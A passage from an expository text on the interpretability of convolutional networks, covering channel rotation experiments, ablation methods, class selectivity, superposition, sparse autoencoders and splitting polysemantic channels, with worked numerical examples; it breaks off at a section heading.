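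Bau and colleagues tested the same claim with Network Dissection. They took an AlexNet trained on photographs of places and replaced the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer with 256 mixtures of them. If f(x) is the list of channel values at one position, the new values are Qf(x), where Q is a random rotation in 256 dimensions. With only two channels, a rotation by 45 degrees would replace a "dog" channel and a "grass" channel with their sum and their difference, both divided by √2. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it.

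The full rotation reduced the number of different concepts with at least one detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. If concepts lay along typical directions, the rotated layer should have matched about as many as the original. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets. The number again fell in both networks, and fell more in the one trained on places. When they retrained the layers after the rotation, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without rotating, so the rotated layer was about equally useful for the task.

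The observations are compatible even though the papers reach conflicting conclusions. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few top images, while IoU uses a mask of the channel's top 0.5% of positions and falls with every labelled pixel the mask misses. A random mixture can have a few similar images at the top and unrelated ones below. Zhou and colleagues report cases like this. For heads, for example, the best mixed direction had highly consistent top images but a lower IoU than the best single channel. The rotated layer also kept about a fifth of its detectors, so some random directions do match concepts. Consistent with this, *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions give interpretable pictures less often than channels do. Szegedy and colleagues were right that random directions can look meaningful, but a few top images couldn't establish that channels are no better.

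The rotation experiment shows only that channels match concepts better than random directions do. A direction chosen to fit a concept might still match it better than any channel does. The degree of alignment may also vary with how a network was trained. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, significantly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. They suspect that it lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training.

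### Why the ReLU favours single channels

Without a ReLU, a layer has no preferred axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this for a small model that compresses its input with a matrix W and reconstructs it with its transpose Wᵀ. Multiplying W by any rotation O leaves the output unchanged, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW.

A ReLU can destroy information when channels mix features. Suppose a layer has to pass on the strengths a and b of two features, neither of which is ever negative. If each feature has its own channel, the ReLU changes nothing. If the channels instead contain a + b and b − a, then a = 1 and b = 1 gives 2 and 0, while a = 2 and b = 0 gives 2 and −2, which the ReLU also turns into 2 and 0. The next layer receives the same values in both cases, so the information about whether the second feature was present is lost. When the task requires that information, this is a reason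 to keep the features on separate channels, or at least to avoid this particular mixture.

One way to check this explanation is to separate the axes on which the activation function acts from the standard axes, which correspond to individual units. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) compares trained networks' activations with both sets of axes and with random ones. The activations lined up only with the activation function's axes. This supports the view that the activation function makes some directions special, rather than anything about the units themselves.

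Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a related theorem about pairs of networks. Suppose that, at each of two neighbouring layers, a linear map plus a constant converts network A's values before the ReLU into network B's. Then in the earlier layer, every axis of A that the task uses matches its own axis of B, up to rescaling. The task uses an axis if its value is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. The proof relies on the bend that a ReLU creates where its input crosses zero. A linear map that loses no information can't remove a bend, so the bends must occur in the same places in both networks.

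The theorem also gives a lower bound on how many axes match. If a layer has 256 axes and no network of this design can solve the task using fewer than 192 of them, at least 75% of the layer's axes match. This explains how training could make a layer's axes more than arbitrary. But it doesn't show that the axes correspond to human concepts, since two networks could share an axis that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

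### Concepts spread over several channels

Fong and Vedaldi made the comparison that the rotation experiment leaves out, between the best single channel and a direction chosen to fit the concept. They used Broden again, mostly with AlexNet. For each of 682 concepts with labelled regions, they learned a weight w_k for every channel in a layer and predicted the region as

M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

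A_k(x) is channel k's activation at a given position, and the bracket is 1 where that activation exceeds the 0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel belongs to the predicted region if that value is above one half. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best channel and learned the weights on one set of images, then scored both on another.

The learned combination did at least as well as the best channel for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the last convolutional layer. When the task was only to decide whether an image contained a concept, it did so for 85% to 90% of concepts in every layer. Even for colours, a combination could do up to four times as well as the best channel. Most of the exceptions involved very small objects or so few examples that the weights overfitted, so they don't show that those concepts have a channel of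 their own.

The number of channels needed varied widely. In the last convolutional layer, marking where a concept appeared in an image worked best with about 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding whether a concept was present took about 15 channels for scenes and up to 50 for most other kinds of concept.

These results count against alignment for most Broden concepts, but they partly depend on which concepts were chosen. A combination of channels can match a broad concept better than any single channel does, even if each channel is aligned with a narrower concept, as with InceptionV1's left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The learned weights also show only that the information is available in the layer. The network itself may never combine the channels that way.

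For about 82% of concepts in the last convolutional layer, channels with a higher individual IoU still tended to get larger positive weights in the combinations. Together with the rotation experiment, this suggests that channels match concepts much better than random directions do, but usually worse than the best direction. More recent scoring methods make it easier to extend these comparisons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives an automated interpretability score, grounded in human judgement, that applies equally to single units and directions found by algorithms. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) likewise defines a unit as any function that gives one number per input, and adds sanity checks for the scores.

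Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often the same channel was the best match for several concepts. About 15% of first-layer channels were the best match for at least 20 of the concepts with labelled regions. Some sharing was unavoidable, since there were more than ten such concepts for every channel in that layer. In other cases, the shared channel may detect a feature that the concepts have in common. Channel 66 in the last convolutional layer matched sheep, horses and cows, and it mostly marked the animals' torsos.

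## What happens when a channel is removed

Labelled photographs can show that a channel responds to beds, but not whether a classifier needs that channel to recognise a bedroom. To test this directly, researchers switch the channel off and count the network's new mistakes. They call this ablation, after the neuroscience practice of damaging brain tissue to learn what it does. The early results seemed to contradict each other. In one set of experiments, channels that strongly preferred a single category were no more important than the others. In another, removing one channel lowered accuracy on a single category by 50 percentage points.

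### Zero, mean and noise ablation

To ablate a channel, an experimenter replaces its activations with values that don't depend on the image, then runs the rest of the network as usual. Zero ablation sets every activation in the channel to 0. Mean ablation sets each activation to an average over a dataset, calculated either separately for each position or once for the whole channel. A related test keeps the original activations and adds random noise to them, usually scaled to how much the channel normally varies.

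Suppose a channel outputs 20 on images that contain beds, which make up a tenth of the dataset, and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 6. If a filter in the next layer gives this channel a weight of 0.5, the channel contributes 10 to that filter's sum when the image shows a bed. Zero ablation reduces this contribution to 0, and mean ablation to 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 6 to the channel leaves the contribution between 7 and 13 about two-thirds of the time.

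Zero ablation measures how well the network performs without the channel, which is also what engineers need to know when they prune a network to make it smaller. Mean ablation holds the channel at its average value, removing only the information that distinguishes one image from another, so it measures how much the network depends on that information. Adding noise measures how precise the channel's value has to be.

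In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed more and more channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Mean ablation did more damage than setting the channels to zero, even though it gives the later layers a typical level of activity. The researchers warn that fixing a channel at a value it rarely takes can do drastic damage by itself. That may explain the result, since the channel in the example never gives its mean value of 2. With many channels held at their means, the later layers receive faint traces of many patterns at once, which no real image would produce.

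Experimenters can zero the filter's weights and bias instead of the channel's activations. The effect is the same unless a step between the filter and the ReLU, such as batch normalisation, adds a constant.

### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether the channels that researchers find easiest to interpret are also the ones that matter most. They measured a channel's preference for one category with a class selectivity index:

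selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

To calculate the index, they averaged the channel's activation over all positions in each image, then over all test images of each class. μ_max is the highest class average, and μ_rest is the average for all the other classes. If a channel averages 6 for ships and 2 for the other nine classes, its index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A channel active only for ships scores 1, and one with the same average for every class scores 0.

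The index can understate how informative a channel is. A channel that gives 6 for five of the ten classes and 0 for the other five separates the two groups perfectly, but its μ_rest is 24/9 ≈ 2.67, so its index is only 0.38. For this reason, Morcos and colleagues repeated their analysis with mutual information, which also captures information about several classes, and got similar results.

One study removed units from three networks: a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual convolutional network for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, it set one whole channel at a time to zero and measured how much the test loss rose. (The loss is the error score that training minimises.) In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095,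 close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels was no more harmful than removing others.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity poorly predicts a channel's importance and that methods such as activation maximisation may be misleading. Their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a class is only one kind of feature. A curve detector responds to clocks, bowls and many other things, so it would probably have a low class selectivity index even if it detected curves reliably. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for other features and that their results may not extend to it.

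### Networks that memorise

The same experiments tested whether networks rely more on single channels when they memorise their training data. Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of some training images, so that a network could fit those images only by memorising them. They then zeroed channels from the last three layers in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images, since shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new images. Accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on true ones. Adding noise to every unit at once gave the same result for digits and CIFAR-10. Such noise shifts a layer's activations in random directions, so the difference doesn't seem to be limited to single channels.

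Shuffled labels are artificial, so they also trained 200 networks of the same design on the normal CIFAR-10 labels. The five that generalised best to new images were more robust to channel removal than the five that generalised worst.

They argue that memorising separate examples takes more of a network's capacity than learning a general pattern, so removing a random channel from a network that memorises is more likely to destroy something it uses. If this is right, heavy dependence on single channels often indicates a poor network, and we shouldn't expect a good classifier to fail whenever it loses a channel.

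### Counting the damage class by class

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the single-channel ablations and also recorded the change in accuracy for each class. The networks were AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. One channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy for bedrooms by 15 points and for youth hostels by 23. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

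Overall accuracy can fall slightly while accuracy on a few scene types falls a lot, because overall accuracy is the average over all 365 types when each has the same number of test images. If removing a channel took one scene type from 100% to 0%, overall accuracy would fall by only 100/365 ≈ 0.27 points. The losses for bedrooms and youth hostels add up to 38/365 ≈ 0.10 points, roughly half of the overall drop Zhou and colleagues measured.

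A selective channel can seem more or less important than an unselective one, depending on how importance is measured. Suppose a network sorts images into 100 classes of equal size. Removing its bed channel lowers accuracy by 20 points on bedrooms and 12 on hotel rooms, but raises it by half a point on each of ten other classes, because the network no longer misclassifies some of their images as bedrooms. The overall loss is (20 + 12 − 5)/100 = 0.27 points. Removing a channel for a common texture lowers accuracy by one point in every class, so the overall loss is 1 point. The texture channel is almost four times as important as the bed channel when measured by overall accuracy, but the bed channel is 20 times as important when measured by the largest loss in any class.

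Zhou and colleagues found that, across the layer, removing a more selective channel tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but caused a larger drop in the most affected class. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half of the channels each lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed. A channel's IoU with its best concept also predicted the size of its largest class drop, though less strongly than class selectivity did.

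The largest of 365 drops will be substantial partly by chance, especially when classes are small. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so five more errors lower a class's accuracy by 10 points. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's channels into random directions, zeroed one of those directions, and rotated back. This generally caused smaller drops in the worst-affected class than removing a channel did. The earlier rotation experiment showed that channels match human labels better than random directions do. This control shows that they also matter more for particular decisions.

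Predicting which decisions depend on a channel is harder. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on channels' concept scores to predict which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy when a given channel was removed. It was right for 39% of the channels in networks it hadn't been trained on. That is far above chance, but a channel's apparent preference still often points to the wrong class.

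The size of these effects depends on the network. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined a digit classifier with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Removing another lowered it by 25.4 points but raised accuracy for the digit 5 by 5.7 points. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) also reports gains for some classes in an audio model. Zeroing 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz had a more targeted effect than zeroing random neurons, and it improved accuracy for country and pop. A channel can therefore influence decisions about classes other than those it seems to represent.

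### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation can only test a network that learned to work with the channel in place. It can't answer whether the network would have done as well if it had never learned selective channels. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · (mean selectivity index)

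A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. Selectivity is averaged over the channels in each convolutional layer and then over the layers.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity reached 0.12, and it declined as selectivity fell below 0.10. In a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value of α tested, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy was only about 25%.

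The network might have kept its selectivity but moved it from single channels to mixtures of channels, which the penalty doesn't cover. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the mixtures with the highest class selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the maximum they found also fell as the penalty increased, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity to mixtures there. In the last two, the maximum hardly changed, so class information remained easy to extract from mixtures close to the output, where it matters most for classification.

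This is good evidence that a network doesn't need class-selective channels to classify images well, but an ordinary network may still depend on the ones it has. The result also leaves open whether networks need channels that are selective for simpler features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, who found that removing channels with a strong preference for one edge orientation harmed accuracy more than removing channels with a weak preference. The index that Leavitt and Morcos penalised would not necessarily count channels with a strong orientation preference as selective.

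### Removing and inserting objects in generated images

The effect of an ablation is visible in the pictures an image generator produces, whereas in a classifier it shows only in the answers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into a picture through a series of layers with channels. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues asked whether some of these channels cause objects to appear or merely tend to be active when the objects appear.

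They first looked for channels whose active regions overlapped with a given type of object in the generated images, much as Network Dissection does for photographs. They then generated two versions of each image, one with a set of these channels forced off and one with the set forced on. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains that the difference in how much of the object appears, averaged over positions and images, measures the set's causal effect.

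In a later paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau and colleagues removed growing sets of tree channels. The generator drew fewer and smaller trees but left the buildings unchanged, and it filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. This is strong evidence that the channels controlled trees specifically, because removing channels that affected the picture in general should have changed the buildings too.

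Researchers can test whether channels are enough to produce an object by forcing them on, but not by removing them. Bau and colleagues could easily add doors to buildings this way, especially where there was already a window, but found it nearly impossible to add one to a tree or the sky. The effect of the same activations depended on the rest of the picture, so we can't describe what a door channel does without considering the other channels.

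These interventions used sets of about 20 channels for each concept. They support the view that the network uses groups of channels for particular objects, but count against the stronger claim that it needs only a single channel for each object. A generator has no input photograph in which to detect anything, so it provides only indirect evidence about detectors in classifiers. For classifiers, Bau and colleagues altered over 1,000 images to cause specific mistakes. The channels that changed most were those they had identified as most important to the original class and the wrong one. This is consistent with the network using these channels, although the alterations changed other channels as well.

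In the earlier paper, Bau and colleagues also removed channels that caused visible flaws, and the generated pictures improved significantly. So a channel can have a clear effect on the output without being useful.

### Recent ablations of whole groups

Removing channels in order of some property can show whether that property predicts their importance. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, a preprint, Shu (2026) ranked channels by their connection to the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat. He traced each channel's activations back to the pixels to get a rough picture, then measured what share of the picture's energy lay on the tail. He then removed channels in this order while the network classified other photographs of Birmans.

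When Shu removed 70% of the channels, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if the tail-related channels were removed first and 0.88 if they were removed last. Random removal gave 0.83. The ranking therefore carried over from one photograph to others of the same breed. But Shu tested only one class and one region, and didn't compare the tail with, say, a patch of background. Channels whose pictures are concentrated in any small area might matter more, whether or not that area is the tail.

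The figure for random removal shows that the network could lose most of these channels and still be fairly confident. Shu found similar redundancy when he kept only 10% of the last-layer channels of a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and trained a new final classifier on them. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. The remaining channels therefore contained enough information for a new classifier, but the original network might have been less accurate with them.

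The effect of removing a group of channels also depends on how the group is chosen. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares groups of units chosen by their activity with groups chosen by their contribution to the output. It uses a vision transformer, which isn't convolutional, so hidden dimensions take the place of channels. In the deeper half of the network, removing the units whose activity best tracked a class hurt performance on other classes more than on that class. Choosing units by contribution made the removal more targeted. In this network, what a unit responded to was therefore a poor indication of how the network used it.

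### Why the size of an effect is ambiguous

Removing a channel may have little effect because other channels carry the same information. Suppose two channels each output 5 when the image shows a bed, and the network outputs "bedroom" if their sum exceeds 3. Removing one channel leaves a sum of 5, so the answer changes only if both are removed. Meyes and colleagues found signs of this in their digit network, where removing two units together did more damage than the total from removing each alone.

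Training can encourage such copies. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network that memorises can withstand this by copying information to just enough units. In their digit experiments, networks trained on random labels withstood ablation up to about the fraction dropout had switched off, then lost accuracy quickly.

*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) measured redundancy directly by removing 2,720 channels, one at a time, from three types of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, then replacing each missing channel with an estimate calculated from eight others in the same layer. Where the removal had raised the loss by more than 0.001, the estimate helped in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage. Among channels that were about equally informative about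 the correct answer, those that other channels could reconstruct more accurately tended to be easier to repair (the rank correlation was 0.22). The remaining differences in how informative the channels were did not predict how easy they were to repair.

This result also makes large effects harder to interpret. The other channels already contained most of the lost information, but the network's accuracy still fell because the later layers had learned to take that information from the missing channel. Damage from ablation shows that the network depends on a channel, but other channels may still carry the same information.

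Setting a channel to zero may have a large effect even if the channel carries no information. Suppose a channel gives 5 for every image, and a filter in the next layer has a weight of 2 for that channel and a bias of −9. Together, the channel and bias contribute 1 to the filter's sum. Setting the channel to zero lowers this to −9, which may push the sum below zero for every image. The ReLU would then always output zero, and the network may fail badly. Mean ablation would avoid this effect, because replacing 5 with 5 changes nothing.

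But mean ablation can set a usually inactive channel to a value it never takes. Even when the replacement value is harmless, removing a channel erases all the information it carries. If a network stops recognising bedrooms without its bed channel, it may have lost information about whether a bed is present, where the bed is, or another feature the channel responds to. One way to separate these possibilities is to replace the channel's activations with those from another image that differs in only one of these respects.

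## Polysemantic channels, superposition and distributed codes

Replacing a channel's activations with those from another image is easiest to interpret when the channel carries one feature, but many channels carry several. For instance, changing the InceptionV1 channel that responds to both cats and cars could alter the information later layers receive about either. Such a channel may exist because the network has more features to represent than channels, but it may also exist in a network with channels to spare. We can't tell which is the case by looking at that channel alone.

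### Four ways to arrange features in channels

Suppose a layer has to represent the amount of fur, f, and the amount of wheel, w, at each position in a photograph. In the simplest arrangement, one channel outputs f and another outputs w. Each channel is then selective, aligned with its feature, and the only channel that carries it.

A layer with a third channel might output f twice. Both copies are selective and aligned with fur, but neither is exclusive.

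The layer might also rotate the features away from the channel axes, much as Bau and colleagues did artificially in AlexNet, so that one channel outputs (f + w)/√2 and the other outputs (w − f)/√2. Both channels then respond to fur and to wheels, which breaks selectivity, alignment and exclusivity. But as long as no ReLU has cut off negative values, someone who knew the angle could rotate the layer back and find one feature per channel.

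In superposition, the features outnumber the channels. If the same two channels also represent feathers, no rotation can give each of the three features its own axis. Their directions have to overlap, so a filter that reads one feature also picks up some of the others.

| Arrangement | Selectivity | Alignment | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per channel | holds | holds | holds |
| One feature copied in several channels | holds | holds | fails |
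| Features rotated away from the channels | fails | fails | fails |
| Superposition | fails for at least one channel | usually fails | usually fails |

The table leaves out use because no arrangement determines whether later layers act on a feature.

Rotation and superposition usually both give a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many channels carries each feature and each channel helps to code several. People often treat the two as the same because both produce polysemantic channels. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish them by defining superposition through the feature directions instead of the channels' responses. On their definition, the directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover every feature to a given accuracy. Features at right angles stay at right angles when rotated, so rotation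 alone doesn't create superposition, even if it makes every channel polysemantic.

### Three features in two channels

The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features in two channels. Suppose fur adds (1, 0) to the two channel values, wheels add (−0.5, 0.866) and feathers add (−0.5, −0.866). These vectors have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. The channel values are taken before any ReLU, which would erase the pattern for feathers by turning it into (0, 0).

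Suppose a position contains a wheel at strength 1 and nothing else, so the channels hold −0.5 and 0.866. To read a feature, a filter in the next layer multiplies the channel values by that feature's direction and adds the products:

wheels: (−0.5)(−0.5) + (0.866)(0.866) = 1

fur: (1)(−0.5) + (0)(0.866) = −0.5

feathers: (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(0.866) = −0.5

The correct answers are 1, 0 and 0. The two errors of −0.5 are interference, caused by the overlap between the directions. A ReLU after the filter sets both to zero, so the next layer gets the correct values. This works for each of the three features at any strength, as long as the other two are absent.

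If fur and wheels are both present at strength 1, the channels hold 0.5 and 0.866. The readings are 0.5 for fur, 0.5 for wheels and −1 for feathers, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The next layer still receives the right pair of features, but at half their strength. If all three features are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel and both channels hold 0, as they do for an empty patch of sky. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

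Interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. Suppose each feature appears independently at 1% of positions. At least one feature is then present at about 3% of positions, but two or more are present at only 0.03%, so the reading is wrong at about one in a hundred of the positions that contain any feature. If each feature appeared at half of all positions, two or more would be present half the time, and the layout would be nearly useless.

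In this example, fur lies exactly along the first channel, but wheels and feathers lower that channel's value, so it isn't selective. A feature can therefore align with a channel that isn't a detector for it. The first channel also contributes to the readings of all three features, so copying only that channel from another photograph would disturb all three readings.

No layout of three features in two channels can have less overlap than this triangle. Shi and colleagues show that for d directions of length 1 in m channels, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, must total at least d(d − m)/m. For three features in two channels the bound is 1.5, which the triangle reaches because each of the six ordered pairs contributes 0.25. Wider layers can hold many more features with little overlap. A related lower bound on the largest overlap between any two features is 0.5 for the triangle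 but only about 0.05 for 1,000 features in 256 channels. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Why training might produce superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such layouts. They generated artificial data with five features of different importance. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small model compressed the five values into two numbers, then reconstructed the original five using a ReLU at the output. Training minimised the squared errors, weighted by importance.

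When the features were always present, the model represented the two most important ones with a direction each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. In a related experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, a model without the ReLU never stored more than the five most important features, however sparse the features were.

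The simplest example of how sharing a channel can reduce error is a pair of features stored in opposite directions. The channel holds a positive value for the first feature and a negative value for the second, and the model makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error when each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability p and absent (value 0) otherwise. Reserving the channel for one feature and always predicting that the other is absent gives an error of p. Sharing the channel gives an error of 2p², because the model gets each feature wrong with probability p². Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, for example, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. Unusually, both features lie along the channel and no other channel carries them, so only selectivity fails.

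The mathematics also shows what the ReLU contributes. When feature i alone is present at strength 1, the interference it causes in the other features costs

Σ_(j≠i) I_j · ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

where I_j is the importance of feature j, W_j is its direction and b_j is a learned bias. In the triangle, every W_j · W_i is −0.5, so with a bias of zero the cost is zero. Without the ReLU, each of the other two features would add 0.25 I_j, and in a purely linear model this kind of cost always outweighs the benefit of storing an extra feature. Small positive overlaps can be harmless too, because a negative bias pushes them below zero, though it also weakens the correct readings.

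Elhage and colleagues argue that images meet the conditions for superposition. Most positions in a photograph contain no dog head or curve, and far more features would help a classifier than it has channels. But these are only reasons to expect superposition. Their experiments used small models and artificial data, and they say it is very unclear how much of the results carries over to real networks.

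### Polysemantic channels without a shortage

A polysemantic channel is weaker evidence of superposition than it seems, because training can produce one even when there is a channel for every feature. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on models with at least as many units as features. The random initial weights can by chance favour the same unit for several features. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activations, can then keep those features on that unit even though others are free. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones.

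*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) adds rotation and noise, such as dropout, to the causes of polysemanticity. Noise can lead a network to spread each feature over several units so that losing one matters less. The units then become polysemantic through redundancy rather than a shortage of units.

A wider layer should reduce the mixing if a shortage of channels caused it, but may not if chance did. If chance was the cause, the same network trained from different starting weights might also mix different features. The polysemantic units that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 therefore show that some channels aren't selective, but not why. Their example of a car feature that moves from its own channel to several dog channels points more towards a shortage, because the network had separated cars from dogs before mixing them. But one example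 can't establish that the later layer held more features than channels, which would require finding and counting the features.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Sparse autoencoders try to find features that single channels don't reveal. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes the list x of a layer's channel values at one position, computes a longer list z, and uses z to rebuild x:

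z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = Σ_i z_i d_i

Each d_i is a direction in the layer, and together they form a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|. The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises activity in z, so the autoencoder learns to describe each position with a few entries. In the example with fur, wheels and feathers, the ideal dictionary would contain the three directions 120 degrees apart, and a wheel alone would activate only one entry.

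Liv Gorton trained autoencoders of this kind on five early layers of InceptionV1 for *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The dictionary for layer 3b had eight times as many entries as there were channels to describe. InceptionV1 runs filters of several sizes side by side, and Gorton used only the branch with 5-by-5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors.

Gorton then tested the entries on drawings of curves at many orientations and radii, following the method of *Curve Detectors*. Some entries closely matched the known curve channels. Others filled several gaps in the family by responding to curves at orientations that no channel covered. So alignment can vary within a family, because the layer has a channel for curves at some orientations but only a mixture of channels for curves at others.

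The autoencoder also split channels that respond to several things. Channel 359 in layer 3b fires for curves at two very different orientations. Of the three entries that contributed most to it, two responded to one curve each and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve entry fell, while the maximum activations of the single-curve entries grew. Channel 376, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, seemed to split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

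Gorton checked the entries against photographs from ten levels of activation, not only the strongest, which avoids a common weakness of feature visualisation. But Gorton calls the work a very early report, and it presents examples without measuring how common they are. Gorton also did not change any entry to see whether the network's decisions changed, so the results are evidence about the entries' selectivity and alignment, but not about whether the network uses them.

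Studying a single branch also hid some features. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on the whole of layer 3b, even the most specialised entries had only about 80% of their positive weight in the 5-by-5 branch, and many were spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers. A search limited to one layer could miss part of such a feature, just as a search limited to one channel can.

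### Testing and splitting a channel

Researchers can also study a single polysemantic channel without learning a new dictionary. Hesse and colleagues reason that if a channel detects the same thing in two types of image, the same channels in the layer below should drive it in both, whereas if it detects two unrelated things, different channels should drive it for each.

To test for polysemantic channels, they first look for channels that are relevant to at least two classes. They estimate a channel's contribution to a class score by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the score with respect to them. A channel is relevant to a class if it provides more than 3% of the total contribution in more than 75% of that class's training images. For each of the two classes, they then compute the average contribution of every channel in the previous layer to the channel being tested. They call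 the channel polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors is below 0.5.

Suppose the previous layer has three channels, and their average contributions are (4, 3, 0) for images of clocks and (0, 3, 4) for images of cauliflowers. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (0 + 9 + 0)/25 = 0.36, and the channel counts as polysemantic. If the vectors were (4, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 0), as they might be for two breeds of dog, the similarity would be 24/25 = 0.96.

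In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues found that channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer was relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", two classes with a similarity of 0.47. That is just below the threshold of 0.5, which they chose by hand because nearly all pairs of classes below it were also far apart in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. A threshold of 0.45 would have missed their main example, so the test can't give a firm count of polysemantic channels. The test also relies on class labels, so it would miss a channel that mixed two textures found in the same classes.

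They then split the channel in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged. In the three-channel example, call the lower channels P (clocks only), Q (shared) and R (cauliflowers only). The procedure replaces the original channel with three new ones:

1. The clock channel keeps the original weights from P and Q and drops the weight from R.
2. The cauliflower channel keeps the weights from Q and R and drops the weight from P.
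3. A residual channel keeps only the weight from Q.

The network adds the clock and cauliflower channels and subtracts the residual, which recovers the original channel because (P + Q) + (Q + R) − Q = P + Q + R. The procedure identifies lower channels that belong to only one class by comparing their average contributions to the two classes. It sets the required margin automatically to make the new channels respond as differently as possible.

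Hesse and colleagues split every channel below the threshold in the layer and measured the new channels on images they hadn't used for the splitting. On images of the first class, the channel meant for that class averaged 114% of the original activation and the other averaged −9%. On images of the second class, the matching channel averaged 125% and the other −21%. The residual was close to 0% in both cases, so the inputs that the two classes shared had little net effect.

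The separation is impressive, but the measurement excludes images in which the original channel contributed 3% or less to the class score. The results don't show whether the layer is in superposition, because a rotated layer could have passed the same test. They show that one channel can carry two signals that the network computes from largely different inputs. Since channel 1660 contributes to the scores of both classes, other channels must help determine whether the network classifies an image as "clock" or "cauliflower".

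### PURE and DUNE

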